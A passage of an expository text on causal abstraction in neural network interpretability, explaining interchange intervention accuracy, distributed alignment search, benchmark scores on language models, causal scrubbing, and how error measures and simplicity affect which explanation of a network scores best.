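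The three operations also show what an algorithm leaves out. The comparison circuit cannot distinguish the pair 1, 0 from the pair 0, 1, because value merge treats them as the same. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect this operation to Yablo's pigeon. But merging can go too far. If B1 had only one value, the algorithm could not represent any effect of the first pair on the answer and would no longer be an abstraction of the network.

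### Interchange intervention accuracy

When some interventions break the equation, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a variable V, it is:

IIA = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[H_{V←s}(b) = L_{V←s}(b)]

D is a set of |D| pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s. H_{V←s}(b) is the algorithm's output on b when V is set to its value on s. L_{V←s}(b) is the network's output on b, translated into the algorithm's terms, when the activations that stand for V are set to their values on s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the sum runs over all pairs in D.

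If the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. Unlike the equation for exact abstraction, IIA compares only the final outputs. The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of inputs, so researchers usually test a sample. For example, a version of the pairs task with three shapes has 81 inputs, which form 6,561 pairs of base and source.

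Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check completely. The algorithm computes "p and q". Its variable V1 copies p, V2 copies q, and the output is true only if both are 1. The network has two neurons:

- H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
- H2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs H1 + H2 − 1, which counts as "true" if it is above 0. H1 stands for V1, and H2 stands for V2.

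| p, q | H1 | H2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The network is right on all four inputs. Now take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 0 as the source, and intervene on V1:

1. In the algorithm, V1 is 1 on the source and V2 is 1 on the base, so the output after the intervention is true.
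2. In the network, H1 is 0.45 on the source.
3. On the base, H2 is 0.50 and H1 is 0.05. The experimenter replaces the 0.05 with 0.45.
4. The output is now 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network answers "false". The two models disagree.

The network fails because each neuron also responds slightly to the other input. When p and q are both 1, these extra contributions add up to 0.1, and without them the output would not rise above 0. The intervention removes both. No ordinary input combines an H1 of 0.45 with an H2 of 0.50, so testing on such inputs would never reveal the problem.

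Each variable has 16 pairs of base and source, so there are 32 interventions in total. The models disagree on 6 of them, which gives an IIA of 26/32, or 81.25%. Four of the six failures are exact ties, with an output of 0. If a tie counted as "true", the score would be 93.75%.

The score also looks better than it should because the algorithm outputs "false" after 24 of the 32 interventions, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. This network agrees with the algorithm on all 24 of those, but on only 2 of the 8 where the algorithm outputs "true".

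Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a failed intervention as a training example to teach a network to follow a chosen algorithm. A single weight update raised the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to 100% without changing the network's answers on the four ordinary inputs. The algorithm is therefore an exact abstraction of the updated network but not of the original, although the two give the same answers on those inputs.

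### Variables spread across several neurons

A low score can mean that the algorithm is wrong, or that the experimenter looked for its variables in the wrong place. A network may spread a variable across several neurons, each of which also helps to store other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with another network that computes "p and q":

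- H1 = 0.940p − 0.342q
- H2 = 0.342p + 0.940q

The output is H1 + H2 − 1.8, which again counts as "true" if it is above 0. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so H1 and H2 are the coordinates of the point (p, q) after a 20-degree rotation.

Take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source. With V1 from the source, the algorithm's output is true. If H1 stands for V1, the network combines an H1 of 0.598 with an H2 of 0.940. Its output is −0.26, so it answers "false". The intervention works if the experimenter undoes the rotation first:

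1. Rotate both points back by 20 degrees. The base changes from (−0.342, 0.940) to (0, 1), and the source from (0.598, 1.282) to (1, 1).
2. Replace the first coordinate of the base with that of the source, which gives (1, 1).
3. Rotate the result forward again, which gives (0.598, 1.282).
4. Let the network continue. Its output is 0.08, so it answers "true" and agrees with the algorithm.

Two of the 32 possible interventions fail with single neurons, but none fail with the rotated coordinates. The algorithm was correct, and the failures came only from looking at one neuron at a time.

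In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and it may involve thousands of neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of directions, k, for the variable to occupy, and starts from a random rotation. The search then swaps those k coordinates between many pairs of inputs and compares the network's output probabilities with the algorithm's answers. After each comparison, it adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, using gradient descent, the same method that trains a network's weights. The weights stay fixed during the search.

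Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the swap as one formula:

h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the lists of activations on the base and the source. R contains the k learned directions, which are at right angles to one another, and Rᵀh gives the coordinates of h along them. The formula replaces the coordinates of h_b along those directions with those of h_s and leaves the rest of h_b unchanged.

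The original method does not learn k, so researchers have to try different values by hand, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns k along with the rotation. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, the rotated swap also lacked a definition of the kind of abstraction it tests. The paper defines this abstraction in two stages: the network is redescribed in new coordinates without losing any information, and the algorithm must then be an ordinary abstraction of the redescribed network.

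Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested DAS on small networks trained on the pairs task. For the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results, the best DAS alignment scored 100%. A search through groups of neurons reached only 60%, and the single-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. For an algorithm that only stores the first object until the last step, DAS never exceeded 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing. All these scores come from the data used to learn the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

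The same researchers then found a case in which a perfect score was misleading. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions that scored 100% for the variable "the first word implies the second". A second search within those directions found a part that encoded the identity of one word, with a score of up to 98%. The directions therefore seemed to hold the two words rather than the result of comparing them. The same test scored about 50% on the network for the pairs task, which suggests that this network had computed whether the pair was equal.

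### Scores on language models

Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters, was the first large language model studied this way. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave the model a price and asked whether it fell between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers used Boundless DAS to test how well the model matched four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

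| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | About 60% |
| The two limits, stored together as one interval | 72% | About 60% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the limits separately. The alignment for the lower limit, learned with one pair of limits, scored 95% when they tested it with another pair. The alignment for both limits still scored 83% when they put irrelevant text before the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

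The algorithm with the highest score is the less complete of the two good ones. It has a variable for the lower limit and leaves the upper limit to the final step. Wu and colleagues think that aligning two variables at once is harder, so the four-point gap is weak evidence against the more complete algorithm. Someone who chose by score alone would still pick the less complete explanation.

Comparing scores between papers became easier in 2025 with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, from Mueller and colleagues. It fixes the tasks, the algorithms and the pairs of inputs, and keeps some of the test data private. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists it among the main tests of whether interpretability methods find real causes. Three of its tasks show how much the scores vary:

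- **Colour questions.** The model reads that a box is brown and then picks the box's colour from four lettered choices. The algorithm finds the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right choice is fourth in the base, which has the letters A to D, and second in the source, which has the letters W to Z. Moving the position from the source should produce "B", and moving the letter should produce "X".
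- **City facts.** The model completes sentences about a city's country, continent or language. The algorithm stores the three facts separately, so moving the country from one city to another should change answers about the country but not about the language. This task comes from an earlier benchmark called RAVEL.
- **Two-digit addition.** The algorithm is the one children learn at school, with a variable for carrying the one. The base might be 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source 30 + 47, which doesn't. Moving the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32.

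The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model at whichever layer scored highest. "All activations" means swapping every activation at the chosen token, and "selected neurons" means swapping only a learned subset of neurons.

| Task | Variable | All activations | Selected neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions | Letter of the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour questions | Position of the answer | 68% | 73% | 91% |
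| City facts | Continent | 62% | 80% | 83% |
| City facts | Language | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| City facts | Country | 53% | 59% | 64% |
| Two-digit addition | Carrying the one | 45% | 58% | 65% |

The perfect scores for the letter are the least informative. Activations close to the output have to contain the answer, so swapping all of them transfers the answer too. The 91% score for the position is better evidence, because swapping all the activations gives only 68%.

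Mueller and colleagues found only weak evidence of a carry variable in Llama-3.1. In Gemma-2, a smaller model, no method scored above 44%, which they regard as no better than chance. They suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Alpaca's, because MIB leaves out every input that the model answers wrongly, whereas the main Alpaca scores include them. The algorithm with both limits scored 88% on inputs that Alpaca got right and 71% on those it got wrong.

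*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that MIB's organisers then held. One team improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions to the search. For Llama-3.1, the best score rose from 64% to 79% for the country and from 83% to 89% for the continent, but stayed at 65% for carrying the one. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear functions can be flexible enough to find variables that the network does not contain, so the gains need further checks.

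By 2026, researchers were using DAS and IIA to study more kinds of behaviour, including how language models choose pronouns and, in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), how they compare measurements. Feucht and colleagues returned to arithmetic in Llama-3.1 and found that the model represents a sum by its place in several repeating cycles, with lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. In the cycle of length 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 all have the same place. This may explain why the carry variable scored so badly, because an algorithm that works this way has no obvious need to carry a one.

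They mainly studied how the model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They used DAS to look for three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. For instance, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Just before one step in layer 18, the starting month and the number to add both scored above 95%. Just after that step, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the score for the resulting month reached 100%. An algorithm that combines the two inputs into the resulting month at that step therefore matches the model very well.

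Feucht and colleagues then moved the same activations into ordinary addition problems. If the activations held only the resulting month, those from "six months after August" should have produced February, or perhaps 2. Instead they tended to produce 14, because August is the eighth month and 8 + 6 = 14. They sometimes produced 114, possibly because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. Across all the month questions, the intervention gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never produced a month. The model was adding ordinary numbers and converting the result to a month in later layers.

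The variable "resulting month" is a value merge. It treats 9 and 21 as the same because both lead to September, although the model still distinguishes them at layer 18. The merge doesn't lower the score, since the test only measures which month the model outputs, but it removes information that helps explain the model's mistakes. On month questions that the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the interventions showed that it had computed the right sum (here, 30) but failed to turn it into the right month.

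## Choosing the error measure and the interventions to test

The "resulting month" variable got its perfect score from a test that compared only the final months, not the sums behind them. How well an algorithm matches a network depends on how we compare two outcomes, how we summarise many comparisons in one number, and which interventions we test.

### A formula with three choices

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* objects that this makes it hard to reason about partial or imperfect explanations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues get their graded version by taking the two sides of the equation for exact abstraction and measuring how similar they are:

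Score = S_{i∼P} [ Sim( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) ) ]

As before, i is an intervention on the network L, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm H, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The other three symbols stand for the three choices:

- **Sim** compares the two outcomes and returns a number, such as 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, or the distance between two totals.
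- **S** summarises these numbers, for example by taking their average or their maximum.
- **P** is a probability distribution that determines how often each intervention comes up in the test.

IIA is the case of this formula where Sim is 1 if the two final outputs are the same and 0 if they differ, S is the average, and P covers interchange interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness, but the formula allows many other measures. For example, researchers can compare the probabilities a network gives to an answer instead of the answer itself.

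The formula also covers methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs. LIME, for example, explains a network's output on one input by fitting a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the network's outputs on similar inputs. For LIME, P covers only changes to the input, and Sim is the distance between the two models' outputs. The simple model can therefore get a perfect score without sharing any steps with the network.

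### An adder that rounds

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the formula with a low-level model that adds two whole numbers exactly and an algorithm that rounds both numbers down to tens before adding them. To make the answers comparable, τ also rounds the exact total down to tens. For 23 + 45, τ rounds the exact total of 68 down to 60, and the algorithm also gives 20 + 40 = 60. For 27 + 45, τ rounds 72 down to 70, but the algorithm still gives 60.

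Suppose each input is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. The algorithm is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The same algorithm can therefore be correctly described as in exact agreement 55% of the time, off by 4.5 on average, or off by 10 at worst.

The agreement rate and average error also depend on the translation τ and the inputs. If τ left the exact total unrounded, the algorithm would agree only when both numbers end in 0, which is 1% of the time, and its average error would be 9. If τ rounds, the algorithm always agrees when every input ends in a digit from 0 to 4 and never agrees when every input ends in a digit from 5 to 9.

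The choice of summary can determine which of two algorithms looks better. For example, a second algorithm might read the exact numbers and give the correct rounded total, except that it outputs 0 whenever the first number is 99.

| Measure | Rounding algorithm | Algorithm that fails on 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 55% | 99% |
| Average error | 4.5 | 1.44 |
| Worst error | 10 | 190 |
| Chance of an error of at least 20 | 0% | 1% |

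The second algorithm is better by the first two measures and worse by the last two. Someone who mostly wants right answers would prefer it, but the rounding algorithm is the better choice if a large mistake would be unacceptable.

It also matters whether a high score is good or bad. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call an algorithm an approximate abstraction if its score is above a chosen cut-off. That works for an accuracy such as 55%, but their rounding example uses a distance, which needs an upper limit instead. Applying "above the cut-off" to the average error would accept the algorithms with the largest errors.

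### Comparing two outcomes

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, developed the theory for scientific models in general, such as a simple model of El Niño based on detailed maps of wind and sea temperature, before it was applied to neural networks. They deliberately don't specify how to measure the distance between two outcomes, because researchers care about different things. If a model predicts both gender and height, one researcher may ignore errors about gender and another may ignore errors about height.

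The same is true of networks. IIA scores a near miss the same as a complete failure. In the "p and q" network from the previous section, all six failed interventions produced outputs of 0 or −0.05, just short of the positive number that counts as "true". A measure based on the size of the output would count these as small errors.

A small difference in the network can also be a large one in the algorithm. In the network that compares two pairs, an output of 0 means "same" and an output of 0.01 means "different". Beckers and colleagues show that if an algorithm matches a network exactly and the network's outcomes then change by at most α, the algorithm may be wrong by up to k × α. Here k is the largest factor by which the translation multiplies any of those changes, and it can be very large.

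The outcomes can be compared in either model's terms. The formula above translates the network's outcome into the algorithm's terms, so it ignores any detail that the translation drops. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, also measure the error in the opposite direction by translating the simple model's outcome back into the detailed model's terms. This second error is never smaller than the first, because it includes the lost detail.

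They tested both error measures on a detailed model of lung cancer and a simple one that contains only smoking and a health index. They chose one abstraction to minimise the first error and another to minimise the second, then compared the two abstractions on two tasks. In one, the simple model had to give the same health index as the detailed model. In the other, the simple model replaced part of the detailed model, and the combined model predicted car accidents.

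| Probability | Smoking | Abstraction chosen in the simple model's terms | Abstraction chosen in the detailed model's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health index of 1: detailed model, then simple model | Off | 61%, 60% | 41%, 50% |
| Health index of 1: detailed model, then simple model | On | 80%, 80% | 68%, 80% |
| Car accident (detailed model alone: 68%) | Off | 26% | 43% |
| Car accident (detailed model alone: 77%) | On | 34% | 68% |

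The first abstraction matches almost perfectly on the health index but is badly wrong about accidents. The second does worse on the index but much better on accidents. Choosing between them is close to the dispute between minimal and complete explanations. People can ignore the lost detail if they only want predictions in the algorithm's own terms, but not if they want to use the algorithm in place of part of the network.

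Zennaro and colleagues also show why a low error in the simple model's terms isn't enough. Shrinking the simple model to a single variable reduced the error of one of their abstractions from 0.385 to 0, but only because a model with one variable contains no causal relations.

### Worst cases and averages

Beckers and colleagues start from the strictest summary, the worst case. They distinguish an intervention from its context, meaning the values that come from outside the model. For a network, the context is the base input. Let d(i, u) be the distance between the two outcomes after intervention i in context u. They define several measures:

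- **Worst case:** the largest d(i, u) over all interventions and contexts. It is 0 only if the abstraction is exact.
- **Expected error:** for each intervention, the average of d(i, u) over contexts, weighted by how likely each context is. The measure is the largest of these averages.
- **Chance of a serious error:** for each intervention, the probability that d(i, u) is at least some size β. The measure is again the largest of these. It suits people who don't mind small errors.
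- **Expected error with an intervention distribution:** many interventions on the network can carry out the same intervention on the algorithm. This measure averages over them, according to how likely each one is, as well as over contexts. It then takes the largest result for any intervention on the algorithm.

The "p and q" network shows how far these can differ. In this example, each disagreement counts as an error of 1, all four inputs are equally likely, and we change one variable at a time.

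| Measure | Where the error is largest | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Any failed intervention | 1 |
| Expected error | Setting H1 to 0.45 fails on two of the four bases | 0.5 |
| Expected error with an intervention distribution | Setting V1 to 1 means setting H1 to 0.45 or 0.50, which fail on two bases and one base | 0.375 |
| Average over all interventions (1 − IIA) | Does not apply | 0.1875 |

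The first three measures are all based on the worst intervention in some sense. IIA averages over the interventions too, so those that cause no error lower the measured error. Here, interventions that set V1 or V2 to 0 never fail, which halves the error from 0.375 to 0.1875.

An average also doesn't show where the failures are. A score of 99% could mean that failures are scattered at random, or that the algorithm is always wrong about one rare kind of input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that, for safety reasons, people may need a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input, while for others perfect faithfulness matters less. Researchers could measure the worst-case error for the first kind and the average error for the second.

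A worst-case error measure can be too strict. Beckers and colleagues point out that the purpose of an abstraction is often to exclude rare cases. The ideal gas law, for instance, is usually meant for gases in equilibrium. Someone who sets a room to 70°F is not thinking of a room with one very hot corner and ice everywhere else, even if the average is 70°F. An intervention distribution can account for the fact that a heater with a fan is far more likely to produce an even temperature.

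Worst-case error has two more problems when applied to neural networks. If each comparison is either right or wrong, one failure in a million comparisons gives the same worst-case error as a million failures, so the graded score becomes a yes-or-no test again. Researchers who test only a sample of interventions also can't know the worst case, because the sample may not include the intervention with the largest error. They can estimate the average error from a sample much more easily.

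### Which interventions to include

The "p and q" network scored 81.25% on 32 interventions. In 8 of these, the base and the source were the same input. Those 8 tested only ordinary accuracy, so the network was bound to pass them. Without them, it passes 18 of 24, and its score drops to 75%.

The network now fails every intervention after which the algorithm outputs "true", so it does no better than a network that always outputs "false". Despite the 75% score, these interventions provide no evidence that the network can combine a p from one input with a q from another.

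Changing two variables at once can reveal more than changing one. Setting H1 to 0.45 and H2 to 0.50 makes the network output "false" on every base input, although the algorithm outputs "true". Beckers and colleagues criticise an earlier measure of the distance between causal models for changing only one variable at a time, since some models differ only when several variables change together.

Sampling all interventions with equal probability is also a choice. In the pairs task with three shapes, an intervention on one variable has 6,561 possible combinations of base and source. An intervention on both variables can use two different sources, which gives 531,441 combinations. Sampling evenly from the full list would therefore almost always select interventions on both variables and rarely test one variable alone.

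Measuring error over a broader set of interventions can make an abstraction less accurate on the question of interest. Zennaro and colleagues wanted to predict lung cancer after changes in a person's environment. They searched for the best abstraction three times, each time measuring the error over a different set of interventions. The simple and detailed models differed on this question by 22 to 28 percentage points with the broadest set, and by 11 to 18 points with the two narrower sets. The search with the broadest set had produced a compromise between many interventions, most of which didn't matter for the question.

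### Swaps that should change nothing

An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks whether the network responds as the algorithm predicts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published by an AI safety research group in 2022, describes a test that makes only those changes that should have no effect if the explanation is right. It allows two kinds of swap:

- If an activation stands for a variable of the algorithm, the experimenter replaces it with the activation from another input on which that variable has the same value.
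- If the explanation says that a part doesn't matter, the experimenter replaces its activation with the one from a random input.

The method works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run. If performance falls, the explanation is incomplete or wrong.

When the base input to the "p and q" network is 1, 1, H1 can take its value from any input on which p is 1, because H1 stands for p. That value is 0.50 or 0.45. H2 can likewise be 0.55 or 0.50. Of the four equally likely combinations, only 0.50 with 0.55 gives "true". The other three bases still give "false" after every allowed swap, so accuracy falls from 100% to 81.25%.

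Redwood Research reports results of this kind as the share of performance recovered, where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are randomly shuffled. It uses the network's loss, a measure of error from training, but accuracy also works. Shuffling the answers here gives an expected accuracy of 62.5%, so the explanation recovers (81.25 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 50% of the performance. The same explanation of the same network can therefore score 81.25%, 75% or 50%.

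IIA and causal scrubbing also differ in which mistakes they miss. The table shows three poor explanations of the three-number adder introduced at the start. In that adder, L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, L1 holds the third, and L2 has no effect.

| Explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but adds that L2 holds the product of the inputs, which gets a weight of 0 in the total | Passes | Passes |
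| L3 holds the first sum, with no mention of L1 | Passes | Fails |
| L1, L2 and L3 each hold all three inputs, and the output adds the first number from L1, the second from L2 and the third from L3 | Fails | Passes |

The claim about L2 is false because L2 is 3 on both [1, 3, 5] and [3, 0, 0], while the products are 15 and 0. Exact abstraction rules out the claim because one activation would have to represent two values. Neither test detects the error because both compare only the final outputs, which L2 doesn't affect.

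The second explanation leaves out some parts of the network, including L1. An interchange intervention on L3 keeps L1 at its normal value for the base input, so the total still matches the prediction. Causal scrubbing replaces the values of the omitted parts, which usually makes the total wrong. An explanation therefore has to include more of the parts to pass causal scrubbing than to pass the interchange test.

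The third explanation passes causal scrubbing because the test never changes an activation. If every neuron holds the whole input, an activation can only be replaced with one from an identical input. An interchange intervention shows that the explanation is wrong. If it were right, moving L3's value from [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] would give 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, but the network gives 14.

Causal scrubbing can give a higher score to an explanation in which more of the network matters. Redwood Research studied a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced, and identified three attention heads that pass the main results to the output. Their explanation recovered 88% of the performance when they added details about how two of the heads work, 84% when they added details about the third instead, and 72% with both sets of details. Each added detail permits more swaps, which gives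 the explanation more chances to fail. In another network, they studied how certain heads continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Their first explanation recovered 35% of the performance. They raised this to 86% by revising the explanation, mostly to let information take more routes through the network.

Redwood Research also warns that an incomplete explanation can pass. A network may use a rule of thumb along with other parts that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule applies, those parts only lower performance. Leaving them out can make the rule seem to explain more of the performance than it does, which hides the absence of parts that help. The method also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. Interchange interventions can't either, since two variables with identical values on every input lead to identical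 predictions.

The way errors are summarized across inputs also matters. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues fit causal scrubbing into their formula by counting how often the outputs match, but Redwood Research compares average loss before and after the swaps. Errors can cancel in an average. If the swaps make a network fail on one input and succeed on another that it used to get wrong, the average loss may not change, even though the network behaves differently on both.

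In a later comment on the post, one author wrote that few people had built on the method, partly because "it makes your explanations look bad". The author thought the explanations deserved their poor scores. Another commenter replied that researchers had used the method with some success on very small networks, but agreed that the low scores it gives were partly why it had not spread further.

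## Weighing simplicity against accuracy

Whichever error measure researchers choose, they can raise an algorithm's score by removing steps from it. At the extreme, the trivial model has no steps and can score 100% on any network that gets its answers right. Researchers therefore need a second measure alongside accuracy, but they disagree about which one to use. Pîslar and colleagues count how many inputs an algorithm explains, while others count parts, bits or the steps in a proof.

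### Seven algorithms for adding three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues trained a network to add three whole numbers, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They wrote seven candidate algorithms for the network, each with one intermediate variable, P. In three, P is one of the numbers, in three it is the sum of two numbers, and in the last it is the total. The output is P plus any numbers that P leaves out. Each candidate describes a stage that the network might have reached by a given layer.

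The table shows what each candidate predicts when the base is 1 + 3 + 5, the source is 4 + 5 + 6, and P takes its value from the source.

| P stands for | P on the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| Y | 5 | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| Z | 6 | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| X + Y | 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Y + Z | 11 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| X + Z | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 | 15 |

Two candidates predict 12, so it takes more than one pair of inputs to tell them all apart.

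The last row is the trivial model, which always predicts the source's total. If an experimenter copied every activation in a layer from the source, the network would have to produce that total, because the later layers would have nothing left from the base. Pîslar and colleagues copied only 256 directions from a layer with 4,608 activations (768 for each of the six tokens in the sum), and the trivial model still scored 100% at all twelve layers. This shows that those directions carry everything the output depends on, but not that the network has added any of the numbers. The score is 100% even in the first few layers, where the three numbers are still separate, because copying all three has the same effect as copying their sum.

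The other six candidates' scores changed from layer to layer. Up to layer 4, the candidates for X, Y and Z alone were highly accurate, so the network had apparently not started adding. By layer 11, only the trivial model still fitted. The scores changed gradually in between, and the candidates for X + Y and for Z did better than the other non-trivial ones. Pîslar and colleagues think X + Y beat the other two partial sums because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at Y it can use X but not yet Z.

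In these middle layers, every candidate except the trivial one was only partly accurate, and a partial score is hard to interpret. If 70% of interventions succeed, the algorithm may be mostly right, or it may be misleading because the network does something else. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network is at different stages on different inputs. An algorithm with a partial score overall could then be exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest.

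### Using different algorithms for different inputs

Earlier studies had looked for the largest set of inputs on which one algorithm matches the network perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues found this too rigid, since a single failed intervention disqualifies a set. They let the required accuracy fall below 100% and let different algorithms cover different inputs.

In their illustration, a combined algorithm adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6, and uses the trivial model when X is above 6. They call the share of inputs that get a non-trivial algorithm the strength of the explanation:

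Strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model / all inputs)

X is above 6 for 400 of the 1,000 inputs, so this combined algorithm has a strength of 60%. Using the trivial model for every input gives perfect accuracy but a strength of 0%, while using one non-trivial algorithm for every input gives a strength of 100%, whatever its accuracy.

To find the strongest explanation at a required accuracy, they assign the inputs as follows:

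1. For each candidate, test every pair of inputs twice, so that each input serves once as the base and once as the source. The pair scores 1 if both interventions succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they score with all the others.
3. Work down the ranking and build a group of inputs whose average score stays at or above the required accuracy.
4. Give the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
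5. Assign any inputs left over to the trivial model.

In an example with eight inputs and a required accuracy of 40%, the procedure assigns five inputs to one algorithm, which scores 45% on them. The second algorithm fails every intervention among the remaining three, so the procedure assigns those to the trivial model, and the strength is 5/8. The procedure is greedy and never revises a choice, so it may miss a better assignment. The strengths it finds are lower bounds on what the candidates could achieve.

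Pîslar and colleagues applied it to layer 7 with required accuracies of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At 90% and above, combinations were stronger than the algorithms they combined, and the combination of all the candidates was the strongest. At 80%, the candidates and combinations performed about equally well.

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". Each has two truth values, an "and" or an "or", and three places where a "not" may appear, which gives 64 inputs. One method works outwards from the innermost brackets. Another uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, which turns this example into "X or not Y". Pîslar and colleagues split the two methods into thirteen candidates (one of them trivial) with one intermediate variable each, and tested them at layer 10.

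When 100% accuracy was required, no single algorithm in the comparisons covered more than half of the inputs. Combining an algorithm that stores whether there is a "not" in front of X with one that stores the result of applying it to X covered 75%. Replacing the second algorithm with one that stores X after applying both its own "not" and the outer one raised coverage to 88%.

When they required only 80%, every candidate and every combination covered all 64 inputs, so the measure no longer distinguished between them. 80% is easy to reach in this task. Suppose the variable is X after its own "not". Its value on the source differs from its value on the base half the time. When it differs, it changes the answer only half the time, since "X and Y", for example, is false whatever X is if Y is false. The algorithm therefore predicts a new answer for only a quarter of interventions, so a swap that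 had no effect on the network would score about 75%. In the addition task, a swap of X with no effect would score only 10%, so 80% is much better evidence there.

Strength can also make the gain from combining algorithms look larger than it is. If one algorithm covers 32 of the 64 inputs at 100% accuracy, the interventions known to succeed are those where both the base and the source are among the 32, which is about 25% of all possible interventions. Adding a second algorithm that covers another 16 inputs raises strength from 50% to 75%, but raises the share of interventions known to succeed only to about 31%. When the base and source belong to different groups, the source has no value to transplant into the variable that the base uses. Inputs are also chosen for each group because they passed certain interventions, and accuracy is then measured on those same interventions. A fairer test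 would check the assignment on other interventions.

### When a combined algorithm is a patchwork

There is a good case for combined algorithms because a network may process some inputs differently from others, and an explanation that describes only one method would then be wrong about the rest. But the same procedure could divide up the inputs of a network that has no such groups, and strength doesn't account for the complexity added by the extra rules. Ten algorithms that split 750 inputs in no obvious pattern have the same strength as one algorithm that covers all 750.

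The rule for choosing between the algorithms can be the longest part of the explanation. A rule like "X is at most 3" is short, but the greedy procedure returns a list of inputs. In the logic task, a list that assigns each of the 64 inputs to one of two algorithms or to the trivial model can take up to 101 bits (64 × log₂ 3). Listing the right answer to every input takes only 64 bits, although that list would not predict the effect of any intervention.

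Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer some ways to tell a better explanation from a patchwork. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One reason they give for needing such a list is that two research groups had explained the same model in ways that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

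Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require an explanation to be valid. It must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, give a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions. The trivial model fails because it has no chain of steps. A full record of every calculation the network performs on an input passes, but they still consider it a poor explanation because it compresses nothing and predicts nothing new. When choosing among valid explanations, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed) and being hard to vary.

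An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve the following quantity:

log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. An extra algorithm for a few awkward inputs has to improve accuracy by more than it adds to the complexity. The philosopher Samuel Schindler counts an added hypothesis as ad hoc if it accounts for the awkward data but neither the original explanation nor background knowledge gives any reason to believe it.

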